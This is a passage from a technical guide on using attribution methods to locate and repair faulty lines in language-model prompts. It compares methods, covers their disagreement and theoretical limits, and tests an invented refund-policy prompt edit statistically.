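| AttnLRP | 21% | 20% | 8% |
| FlashTrace | 46% | 40% | 8% |
| DeltaTrace | 67% | 47% | 14% |

With eight facts, even the best method was only slightly better than chance. DeltaTrace's scores followed almost the same pattern on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, at 72%, 54% and 15%. Some of the decline may be mechanical, because eight facts take up more of the 10% allowance than two. The columns in Pan and colleagues' table differ in the number of facts, although they describe their version of this experiment as a test of context length. The results are therefore better evidence about prompts with many causes than about long prompts.

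Sentence masking did far worse than chance when the prompt contained eight facts, likely because the model's stored reasoning still contains the answers after a sentence is masked. Scoring larger units, such as sentences, doesn't help if the target is badly chosen.

Liang and colleagues also used 48 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts. A method succeeded on a question if every supporting sentence was in the top-scoring 30% of the text. On Qwen3-8B, AttnLRP succeeded on 88% of the questions, DeltaTrace on 85% and sentence masking on 35%. On Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace succeeded on 96% and FlashTrace on 58%. The better methods appear to do more than trace a copied word, but someone using them this way would still have to read 30% of the text.

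None of these tests involves a rule that conflicts with an example. A team could build such a test by planting a faulty example in its own prompt and confirming that the example changes the answer. It could then add irrelevant text in stages and record the faulty example's attribution rank at 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 tokens.

### Scoring from coarse to fine

For a long prompt, it is usually better to score large segments first and divide only those that matter. Deleting a whole section avoids adding up thousands of tiny token scores, and having fewer candidates means fewer high scores by chance. Pan and colleagues, following code by Walker and Ewetz, masked sentences instead of single tokens when they ran perturbation methods on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. This typically made the methods 20 to 50 times as fast.

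Here is a possible plan for a 10,000-token prompt with 400 sentences:

| Stage | Segment length | Segments deleted in turn | Segments kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections | 500 tokens | 20 | 3 |
| Paragraphs | 100 tokens | 15 | 3 |
| Sentences | 25 tokens | 12 | The main suspects |

The plan takes 48 runs, including one of the full prompt, compared with 401 for deleting every sentence in turn. Token scores become useful at the end, when the engineer has a few suspect sentences and wants to know which words in them matter.

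The segments should follow the structure of the prompt. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) splits prompts at headings, list items and similar boundaries, then uses a language model to merge very short pieces and divide long ones. It masks each segment in turn and averages the change in error over the examples the model got wrong. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the average fall in error is the share of failures fixed by masking the segment. For instance, if masking a prompt's refund examples fixes 9 of 20 failures, the error falls by 0.45.

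This calculation needs only the model's replies, so it also works for closed models. Sampled replies vary by chance, so an engineer should rerun the full prompt on the same 20 cases. If the model gets 3 of them right, masking the segment has fixed only about 6 more cases than rerunning alone.

The coarse stage can discard the section that contains the fault. Suppose a section includes a faulty example that raises Δ by 1.9 and a firm rule that lowers it by 1.8. Deleting the whole section changes Δ by only about 0.1, so the engineer would drop that section from the search. The coarse stage can also miss a fault that appears twice, as AttriBoT's paragraph shortcut can.

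The engineer can catch faults repeated across sections by deleting random groups of sections as well as single ones. The attention score that Wang and colleagues use in AttnTrace takes little compute and can serve as a second test when effects within a section oppose each other, because one line with high attention can be enough to keep a passage in the search. Keeping any section that either test ranks highly adds a few runs at the next stage.

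Wang and colleagues also warn that the probability of a reply can depend on the length of the context, so part of the effect measured by deleting a 500-token section may come from the change in length. For the top few sections, the engineer can repeat the test, replacing each section with neutral text of the same length. Once the search reaches a single sentence, the engineer can delete only that sentence from the full prompt to see whether it still matters.

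## What to do when methods disagree

Two attribution methods can highlight different lines of the prompt for the same failure. One method may be wrong, the methods may be measuring different things, or the prompt may contain overlapping text that has no definite order of importance. The engineer needs to know which explanation applies before choosing a line to edit.

### Measuring agreement

Here are invented scores from two methods for the refund failure. The ranks depend on the size of each score and ignore its sign.

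| Segment | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Rule | −0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tone line | 0.4 | 3 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Customer's question | 0.3 | 4 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Role line | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement. All but one said that raw scores from different methods aren't comparable, so the resulting measures use only ranks and signs. The table applies five of them to the refund scores, with k = 3 for those that look at the top k segments:

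| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both methods include | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k in the same position | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that both include with the same sign | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs in the same order | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Spearman rank correlation | How closely the full rankings match, from −1 to 1 | 0.70 |

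The formula for the rank correlation uses d, the difference between a segment's two ranks, and n, the number of segments:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.70

Some papers instead measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across the two lists. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) does this for the top 20 tokens. For the refund scores, the Jaccard index is 2/4 = 0.50, while feature agreement is 0.67.

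The methods disagree about whether the rule contributes to the error or counteracts it, and so about whether deleting the rule would help, even though their rank correlation is 0.70. Their feature agreement of 0.67 is only slightly above chance, because two random rankings of five segments would share 60% of their top three on average.

### How much methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on tables of personal data, news sentences and photographs. For text, they used an LSTM that sorted news by topic and compared the top 11 words from each method, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement, which counts only words that two methods put in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs, though chance would give only about 0.02. Feature agreement, which counts shared top words in any order, was 0.61 between gradient and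 gradient times input, compared with about 0.25 by chance. The methods therefore agreed to some extent, but an engineer who read only the top few words would often draw different conclusions depending on the method.

Results on photographs suggest that methods agree more when they score larger units. LIME and SHAP scored whole regions of each picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. The two pairs also used different methods, so unit size may not explain the whole gap.

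Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Their main reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their intuition (32%) and a habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. The paper's widely quoted finding that 86% of people use arbitrary rules or have no way to resolve disagreements is based on only 14 people who said they encountered disagreements at work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

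Evidence from generative models is less direct. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had Llama models answer questions and then explain their answers. They compared the prompt words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense questions, the average rank correlation was 0.18 when they scored the words with LIME and 0.42 with a version of integrated gradients. The choice of method therefore changed how well the model's explanations appeared to match its answers.

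Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to make the two sets of words more similar. Training on one method's scores didn't improve the match measured by the other. They take this as a sign that the methods capture different kinds of relevance. However, they didn't directly compare the two methods' scores for the same answer, and they ran each method on a slightly different implementation of the model.

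### Methods that answer different questions

Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy, from July 2026, traces many disagreements to five choices that a method makes, often without the user noticing:

| Choice | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a part to be absent? | Delete a line, or average over likely replacements |
| Reference | What does the method compare the input with? | Zero embeddings, or another prompt |
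| Path | How does the input change on the way from the reference? | A straight line, in integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count? | One line missing, or a random half |
| Conservation rule | What does the method pass back through the layers, and how does it divide it? | AttnLRP's equal halves at each product |

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct until someone has settled the choices that apply to each method, such as the baseline. They cite work in which changing the baseline for integrated gradients reversed the sign of most features' scores, even though the model and input stayed the same. They consider this a fault only if a researcher doesn't report the baseline or presents the scores as the only valid ones.

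*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) sets out further choices that arise with generated text, such as which tokens can receive credit. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and someone asks what produced "noir". If every earlier token can receive credit, much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one. Restricting credit to the prompt makes "black" score highest, even though the model, output and attribution method are the same.

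Nguyen measured this with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 factual questions. When all earlier tokens could receive credit, the model's own words got 29% of it and the question got 25%. Because the model's words depended on the question, these shares don't show that the question mattered less. Nguyen calls that mistaken inference the self-attribution fallacy, and it can lead to the wrong repair. If a summary contains an invented fact, an attribution map dominated by the model's own words might lead someone to change how the model generates text, while a map restricted to the source document could reveal a misleading passage.

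A deletion test may not reveal that two methods measure different things. The distribution and uncertainty versions of Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes do not depend on which token the user wants to explain, yet they did well on deletion tests that measured that token's probability.

### When one method is wrong

When two methods do address the same question, a test can show that one is worse. Tan and colleagues compared three methods on 60 real failures by masking the top-scored tokens until the model no longer predicted the wrong token. AttnLRP and CP-LRP succeeded every time, with an average of 1.7 and 2.0 tokens masked, respectively. Plain gradients failed in some cases and gave their highest scores to largely irrelevant words, such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

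Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for errors in attribution methods by training classifiers on data with nothing to learn. Each input was a random sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with a random label. Over thousands of inputs, the top attribution score should have fallen equally often on every position and every kind of token. But with ModernBERT, a recent small classifier, plain gradients were strongly biased towards the first token, and integrated gradients were biased towards full stops over commas.

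Of the six methods tested, the one that differed most from the others was also the most biased, on both random data and real sentences. This gives an engineer some reason to distrust a method that disagrees with the rest, although the evidence comes only from small classifiers.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what a user can infer from scores that are complete and linear, such as those from SHAP and integrated gradients. A model with one input shows the problem. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0:

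| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The output follows a straight line between these points and continues at the same slope just beyond 1. With one input, completeness requires the score to equal the total change in output from the baseline, so both models get a score of 1. The score therefore can't distinguish them, even though a small increase in the input raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

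Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any score and any two behaviours near the input, if the class of possible models is rich enough. Suppose a user applies a rule to the score to decide whether the output is rising, and the rule recognises every rising model at least 80% of the time. The rule will then be right at most 20% of the time for some falling model. A user who ignored the score and guessed "rising" 80% of the time would do equally well.

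Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) later wrote in *The Attribution Impossibility* that the theorem proves completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement unavoidable. The theorem is narrower than that, and it isn't about whether methods agree.

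The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove are reliable for small enough changes. Methods outside the theorem can still fail, though. In experiments on tables and images, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables but were no better than chance on images.

Deleting a line is a much larger change than the theorem covers. In the example, setting the input to 0 lowers both outputs by exactly 1, as the score predicts. With several inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so an individual score can be wrong about the effect of a deletion, as happens when two faulty examples overlap.

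Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the direct testing they recommend would take about 20,000 runs to show reliably whether a model responds to small changes in ten numerical inputs. Testing a few disputed prompt lines, each either present or absent, takes far fewer runs.

### Overlapping words and undetermined rankings

Caraker and colleagues' result, from May 2026, is about features that carry nearly the same information. They prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

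- **Faithful:** it follows the scores of each trained model.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair in order, without ties. (Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense.)

A ranking of words by importance can't be complete, stable across training runs and faithful to every model if retraining can reverse the order of two words. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on "not" than on "bad", and another run produces the reverse. A complete and stable ranking has to put the same word first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The argument assumes that training can produce both models, so its practical importance depends on how often retraining changes the order.

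Correlation alone isn't enough to make a feature ranking unstable. On a breast cancer dataset, the order of two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, which is close to chance. But on a loan dataset, the order was stable for all three correlated pairs, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

Caraker and colleagues also ran a small test on DistilBERT, an older language model. They added random noise to the attention weights of each of ten copies and ranked words by average attention. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% had a flip rate above 10%, and the rate for "not" and "bad" was 40%. When they fine-tuned the model with five different seeds instead, only 14.5% of pairs were unstable, and the full rankings had an average correlation of 0.96.

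The fine-tuning result is more realistic, because nobody deploys a model with random noise added to its weights. Even 14.5% may sound worse than it is, since with five models, one that differs from the rest is enough to exceed the 10% threshold. The paper calls the test "preliminary evidence" and doesn't claim that its theorem extends to attention.

An engineer debugging a prompt has one fixed model, so the theorem doesn't prevent a faithful ranking of the prompt's lines. The theorem matters more when the provider replaces the model, because two lines that state the same rule may swap ranks. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties, but retraining a large language model that many times is impractical.

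Treating overlapping lines as one segment is much easier. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some theoretical support for this by proving that scores for individual features can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can avoid the problem.

### Resolving a disagreement

The following procedure checks for mismatched questions before spending runs on ablation:

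1. Give both methods the same target, such as Δ at the token where the reply went wrong. Hold the same earlier text fixed, and let only the prompt receive credit.
2. Use the same baseline or the same kind of removal where the methods allow it. Otherwise, write down the difference.
3. Combine the scores into the same segments, and merge lines that repeat each other.
4. Compare the top few segments and their signs. List any segment that only one method ranks highly or that has opposite signs.
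5. Delete each disputed segment from the full prompt, then delete them together, and record Δ each time. Repeat with neutral replacement text of the same length, to check that the content matters.

In the invented example at the start of this section, suppose you find in step 1 that method B was explaining the logit of "Yes" instead of Δ. When method B is applied to Δ, its score for the rule changes from 0.5 to −0.7, and the methods agree on the direction of the rule's effect.

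Other disagreements will survive the first four steps. Suppose the prompt also contains a note to staff about generous refunds. Method A ranks the worked example first, and method B ranks the note first. Δ is 1.39 for the full prompt, and these are three possible results of step 5:

| Fall in Δ without the example | Without the note | Without both | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | The example causes the error, as method A indicated |
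| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | Either line is enough to cause the error, so neither ranks above the other |
| 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | The error needs both lines, and deleting either one corrects the answer |

Testing two disputed lines takes four runs for the deletions, including one of the full prompt, and three more for the replacements. The shop can rescore the stored reply in all seven runs, but it has to generate new replies to find out whether customers would get the right answer.

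### When methods agree

Agreement is useful evidence only if the methods tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each prompt has five segments, and two methods each rank the correct segment first in 60% of prompts. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other four segments, the methods agree in 40% of prompts, and their shared choice is correct 90% of the time.

Now suppose that in 30% of prompts, both methods give the top score to the same long but irrelevant policy section, and that their other mistakes are independent. Each method is still right 60% of the time. They now agree much more often, in 82% of prompts, but their shared choice is right only 63% of the time, so agreement tells the engineer little more than one method alone would.

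Shared flaws are common because many methods are closely related. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on tabular data, gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, and plain gradients with SmoothGrad. Sarpong and Commey note that a basic form of LRP and gradient times input always give identical scores in one simple class of networks. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compared 12 methods that trace outputs back to training data, also found that methods in the same family agreed closely but were poor substitutes for methods in other families.

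Unrelated methods can also share a flaw if the engineer sets them up the same way. If both hold the model's written reasoning fixed, both can give the faulty worked example a score near zero. If both change one line at a time, both can miss a mistake that appears twice. Matching the settings, as the procedure requires, makes the scores comparable but shared errors more likely. The engineer should therefore delete the highest-scoring segment and rerun the prompt even when the methods agree.

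## Turning a score into a prompt edit and testing the edit

Deleting a segment can confirm that it influenced the failure, but the engineer still has to choose an edit, and attribution scores don't indicate which one to make. In the refund prompt, the options include correcting the worked example, deleting it, strengthening the rule and adding a new instruction.

### Why influence doesn't name the repair

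The best edit may be to text with a low score, or to text that isn't in the prompt yet. These invented scores are for Δ, the gap between the logits of "Yes" and "No":

| Text | Score | Possible explanation | Edit to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.9 | The example is wrong | Correct it |
| "40 days ago" in the customer's question | 0.8 | The model needs this fact | None |
| Rule | −0.9 | The rule opposes the error, but too weakly | Strengthen it |
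| Rule, in another version of the prompt | 0.0 | The model ignores the rule | Reword or move it |
| "If an example contradicts the rule, follow the rule" | None | The prompt doesn't contain this line | Add it |

Of the high-scoring parts of the prompt, only the worked example scores high because of a fault. The customer's "40 days ago" has the next-highest score, but the model needs it to answer.

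A score near zero is harder to interpret. Deleting a rule may change nothing because the rule doesn't apply to the question, because another line repeats it, or because the model ignores it. The engineer can check the last possibility by rewriting the rule. Suppose deleting it leaves Δ at 1.39, but replacing it with "Never grant a refund after day 30, even if an example does" lowers Δ to −0.40. Then the rule was worth editing even though its score was zero. This is a reason to list the requirements that the wrong answer broke before looking at any scores, and to test a firmer version of each.

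An attribution heat map scores only the tokens in the prompt, so it can't show that an instruction is missing. One sign of a missing instruction is that the wrong answer stays likely however much of the prompt the engineer removes. If P(Yes) is still 0.60 when the prompt contains only the customer's question, the model already leans towards granting refunds, and the prompt needs a line to counteract this.

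The same problems arise with search queries. Garouani and Mothe (2026), in *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting*, point out that attribution shows which words matter to a search system but not how to fix them. They keep low-scoring words in the query because they may express constraints that the system fails to use.

### What attribution revealed about real failures

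Tan and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on failures that weren't constructed for an attribution test. They used a contrastive target, and ran small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Average input tokens | Failures | Failures with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions, such as avoiding commas | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| MATH | Solve mathematical problems | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
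| EvalPlus | Write code | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |
| GAIA2 | Act as an agent with tools | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |

About 196 of the 926 failures were usable. Four language models each proposed the token where a reply went wrong, and people checked the proposals. On the three benchmarks with short prompts, at least two of the four models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89%.

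For about two-thirds of the IFEval and GAIA2 failures, the researchers found no alternative token that would correct the reply. They also required Δ to be above 1, because rounding inside the model can produce smaller gaps. The results therefore describe failures that depend on a single token.

The researchers could identify a pattern from the AttnLRP heat map alone for most of the usable failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on relevant text, as in the earlier example where the model ignored a ban on commas. Too much weight on irrelevant text was also common on EvalPlus and GAIA2.

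In one EvalPlus task, the model had to list the even digits between two numbers, a and b. It started its loop at a instead of at the smaller of the two. The text "(a" in the function's header had a high score, but the header is correct and the program needs it. A more promising edit would be to add a line saying that a may be larger than b, although one of the worked examples in the prompt already implied this.

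Some heat maps highlighted the right words but didn't explain the outcome. One prompt included an instruction to repeat the user's request before answering. The model had already done so and should have continued with an opening bracket, but it wrote "First", a word from the instruction. "First" had a large positive score, and the text about brackets had substantial negative scores. Yet Δ was 5.25, which made "First" about 190 times as likely as the bracket. The researchers had to trace the competition between the two tokens through the model's layers to see how "First" became the more likely one.

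Attribution worked worst on mathematics, where a large share of the failures remained unexplained even after this tracing. In one case, the model had to calculate 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41, and wrote 0 instead of 1 as the second decimal. No part of the prompt caused that mistake, so giving the model a calculator would help more than rewording the problem.

The patterns also depend on who reads the heat map. Two annotators independently sorted failures by whether the model put too little weight on relevant text, too much on irrelevant text, or both. Before they discussed the definitions, they agreed on 39% of the IFEval cases, 40% of the MATH cases and 58% of the EvalPlus cases. The final IFEval labels put 70%, 5% and 25% of cases in the three groups, and two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree about 56% of the time. After the discussion, the annotators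 agreed on 83% of 24 EvalPlus cases. Tan and colleagues report no agreement figures for GAIA2, the only benchmark with long prompts.

A comparison with larger models gives some support to the idea that the smaller ones ignored instructions. On the same IFEval failures, the instructions' overall score was not negative in the 0.6-billion-parameter model but was clearly negative, counting against the error, in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models. Where the larger models still made the mistake, the scores barely changed. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the scores divide up Δ, which becomes negative when a larger model prefers the right token, and the scores tend to fall with it.

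### What the masking test measured

In the earlier masking test on 60 failures, AttnLRP required masking an average of 1.7 tokens before the model stopped predicting its wrong token. Plain gradients required 3.7 and failed on two of the 60.

But a model can stop favoring its wrong token and still give a wrong answer. If masking "45" in the refund prompt makes "Please" the most likely first word, that counts as a success in the test, even if the reply continues "Please send it back for a full refund". Tan and colleagues didn't report how often the right token replaced the wrong one, and they didn't test any rewritten prompts.

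The test also doesn't compare masking the selected tokens with masking random ones. Masking two random tokens in a 54-token prompt might sometimes change the prediction too, because it damages the text. Masking can also only remove influence, while the most common pattern was too little influence from a relevant instruction. Testing a repair for that pattern would require strengthening the instruction and generating a new reply.

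### Replacing one token or changing its attention

Zhang and colleagues edited prompts based on attribution scores. One experiment used 1,225 prompts known to provoke toxic replies. The software took target words from a list of toxic terms, found the prompt tokens that most influenced those targets, and replaced those tokens with spaces. Mistral-7B then generated up to 20 tokens from each edited prompt, and an automatic service rated the output's toxicity from 0 to 1.

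The goal of the other experiment was to change the sentiment of replies to 5,000 neutral prompts. In each prompt, the software replaced the token that most influenced sentiment with the word "negative" or "positive". A classifier then judged the reply.

| Scores used | Average toxicity | Negative replies after inserting "negative" | Positive replies after inserting "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.53 | 53.6% | 46.4% |
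| TokenSHAP | 0.41 | 80.2% | 68.3% |
| AT2 | 0.28 | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) | 0.24 | 89.7% | 81.5% |

All the edits had the intended effect on average, and ABO, the researchers' own method, did best throughout. In the sentiment experiment, every method inserted the same word, so the gap of 20 percentage points between AT2 and ABO shows that the choice of token to replace mattered.

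Neither experiment shows how much the scores contributed in total, because neither includes edits to random tokens. Putting the word "negative" almost anywhere in the prompt probably makes a reply more negative. If replacing a random token with "negative" produced 65% negative replies, AT2's scores would have added four percentage points. For toxicity, a useful comparison would be to blank out every word in the prompt that appears on the list of toxic terms, which requires no attribution.

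The paper's reasoning test is closer to debugging. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 math problems that a DeepSeek model had answered wrongly after misreading or overlooking a word. One problem said that 25% of the remaining students took jazz, but the model calculated 25% of all the students. When the researchers increased the model's attention to "remaining", it answered correctly. This kind of change corrected 45 of the 50 errors.

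This is a high rate, but people, rather than an attribution method, read each problem and picked the overlooked word. The repair then increased the model's attention to that word without changing the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prompt edit, such as capitalizing or repeating "remaining", would work. It also didn't test extra attention on a different word, so some of the answers might have changed whichever word was picked.

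Two of the six corrected answers that the paper prints are also wrong. In one problem, an employee earns 600 a month and gets a yearly rise of 10% of her initial salary. After three rises, she earns 780 a month, or 9,360 a year, but the corrected answer is 10,541.52. In the other, four visitors ring a doorbell 20, 25, 70 and 60 times, a total of 175, but the answer is 605 both before and after the change. The figure of 45 may therefore be too high.

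A high score can also point to text worth improving. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to prompts that ask a model to write optimisation algorithms. The example code and the instructions attached to it had the most influence on the result. They then gave the model strong existing algorithms as examples. Their approach had the best average rank against six rival methods in five of six benchmark-model combinations. The scores suggested where to make the change, but anyone who knows that models imitate examples might have tried the same change without them.

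### Using scores to shorten prompts

Automatic systems use attribution scores on a much larger scale, often to shorten prompts. *ProCut* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a prompt template into segments, measures how each affects accuracy on 20 training examples and keeps the highest-scoring segments. Because these scores are based on accuracy over many inputs, they are closer to what someone editing a prompt needs than scores for a single wrong answer.

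Xu and colleagues tested ProCut with GPT-4.1 mini on 12 tasks. The full prompts scored 0.817 on average. The table shows the scores after shortening:

| How the segments were chosen | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| A language model's ranking after two trials | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Leave-one-out looks far better than random selection, but random selection can delete the question. If it keeps half the segments, about half the prompts lose the question and score close to zero. If the other prompts score about 0.82, the average would be 0.41, close to the measured 0.36. A fairer baseline would always keep the question and choose randomly among the other segments.

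In the last row of the table, a language model that read the segments and saw the results of two trial versions did about as well as leave-one-out, which also calls the value of detailed scoring into question. For short templates with familiar parts, such as a role line, examples and a question, reading the prompt reveals most of what matters.

Xu and colleagues also shortened two prompts in commercial use, by 73% and 84%. Accuracy stayed the same for one and improved slightly for the other. These reductions are useful, but they tested the second prompt on only 46 examples, so a single answer changed its accuracy by two percentage points.

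Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, used better controls. They kept the highest-scoring tokens in one test, random tokens in another and the lowest-scoring tokens in a third. These are the accuracies for OpenAI's o3-mini with scores from DecompX, a method that follows each token's contribution through all parts of a model:

| Tokens kept | Mathematics, 80% kept | Mathematics, 50% kept | Sentiment, 80% kept | Sentiment, 50% kept |
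|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 85.0% | 53.3% | 84.2% | 64.1% |
| Random | 38.1% | 1.1% | 94.2% | 89.3% |
| Lowest-scoring | 4.5% | 1.4% | 85.7% | 69.6% |

On mathematics, the scores clearly identified tokens the model needed, but keeping even the best selection of 80% of the tokens lowered accuracy from 96.1%. On sentiment, keeping random tokens worked much better than keeping the highest-scoring ones, which did worse than even the lowest-scoring ones. Without the random comparison, someone might have concluded that removing any 20% of the tokens would lower accuracy that much.

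The scores came from a small BERT model, not from o3-mini, so the poor result doesn't show that attribution computed on the answering model would fail. Raiyan and colleagues warn that their method may delete negations, numerical limits and safety instructions, and advise against using it where every constraint matters. The refund prompt is such a case, because deleting "30" to save one token could remove the rule.

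### Using scores to rewrite prompts

HAPO, the method in *Learning from Prompt itself* (January 2026), repairs prompts automatically:

1. Mask each segment in turn and measure the change in error on questions that the model got wrong.
2. Combine these scores with the results of earlier edits, and select four segments.
3. Propose edits to them: replace, insert, delete, reorder or refine.
4. Try the edits on separate questions, and favour those that raise accuracy.
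5. Have a language model write a new prompt based on the best edit, and repeat.

HAPO had the highest accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o on school mathematics, it scored 83.4%, compared with 81.9% for TextGrad, which revises prompts using written criticism. The other methods differ from HAPO in many ways, so these results don't show what attribution contributed.

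Two ablations come closer. On a task about sports, HAPO scored 76.8%, compared with 71.9% without the instruction to concentrate on weak segments and 70.2% with random selection. On a task with images, the corresponding scores were 65.7%, 60.2% and 58.3%. However, the paper describes random selection only briefly and contrasts it with selection that uses the full editing instructions, so the random version may also have had weaker instructions.

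The paper's formula, as printed, also doesn't pick out the segments that caused the errors. It subtracts the full prompt's error from the masked prompt's error. If each error counts as 1, then on questions the model got wrong, the result is −1 when masking fixes the answer and 0 when it doesn't. Selecting the highest scores would therefore favour segments whose removal fixed the fewest failures. The program may correct this by reversing the sign.

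Garouani and Mothe provide the cleanest comparison. They computed integrated gradients for each word in a search query and gave the words and scores to a language model, which rewrote the query. In a control condition, the same model rewrote the query without scores. The table shows nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results:

| Search system and subject | Original query | Rewritten without scores | Rewritten with scores |
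|---|---|---|---|
| SPLADE, medicine | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.364 |
| SPLADE, finance | 0.341 | 0.288 | 0.337 |
| SPLADE, science | 0.677 | 0.660 | 0.696 |
| TCT-ColBERT, medicine | 0.390 | 0.339 | 0.394 |
| TCT-ColBERT, finance | 0.356 | 0.324 | 0.366 |
| TCT-ColBERT, science | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.636 |

Rewriting with scores beat rewriting without them in all six cases and beat the original query in five. Keeping only the high-scoring words did much worse than the original query, so the low-scoring words were useful too. For "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", nearly all the weight was on "chicken nuggets", and the rewritten query was "What are the ingredients in chicken nuggets?". The scores may have helped the language model keep "chicken nuggets", but the model itself added the useful new word, "ingredients".

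Even here, the benefit may not come from the information in the scores. Seeing a list of words with numbers could lead the rewriting model to edit more carefully, whatever the numbers are. Shuffling the scores would test this, because the model would get the same numbers attached to the wrong words. If the improvement remained, it would not be due to the information in the scores.

None of these studies isolates the value of attribution for repairing faulty instructions to a language model. To do that, researchers could give the same editor, human or automatic, several dozen failing prompts under three conditions: with real scores, with shuffled scores and without scores. The editor would get the same number of attempts in each condition, and the researchers would test the edits on new inputs. If edits made with real scores clearly worked better than those made with shuffled scores, that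 would show that the scores help. If they worked no better than edits made without scores, the team could skip computing the scores.

### Testing the refund edit

Whatever led the engineer to an edit, the edit needs its own test. Suppose the shop writes 70 questions before changing its prompt. It uses 20 of them to compare edits and holds out the other 50 until it has chosen one. With invented results, the 20 development questions give:

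| Edit | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Delete the worked example | 15 |
| Strengthen the rule | 16 |
| Change the worked example's answer to "No" | 18 |

The shop chooses the corrected example and runs the old and new prompts on the held-out questions:

| Type of question | Questions | Right before | Fixed | Broken | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund within 30 days | 20 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
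| Refund after day 30 | 20 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 18 |
| Other subjects | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 50 | 31 | 15 | 2 | 44 |

The edit raises the number of right answers from 31 to 44. An exact McNemar test checks whether chance could explain this. It uses only the 17 questions whose result changed. If the edit made no real difference, each of these would be as likely to be fixed as broken, like the toss of a coin. The probability of two or fewer broken questions is:

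(1 + 17 + 136) / 2¹⁷ = 0.0012

Doubling this to allow for an equally extreme result in the other direction gives p = 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result supports the edit but doesn't necessarily support the heat map that led to it.

### Why the questions must be new

The held-out questions shouldn't include the original failure, a customer on day 40, because the engineer chose the edit to fix it. An instruction such as "Refuse refunds on day 40" would fix that failure and almost nothing else. The set should cover what customers ask, including questions about days 29, 30 and 31, questions that give a purchase date instead of a day count, and questions about delivery.

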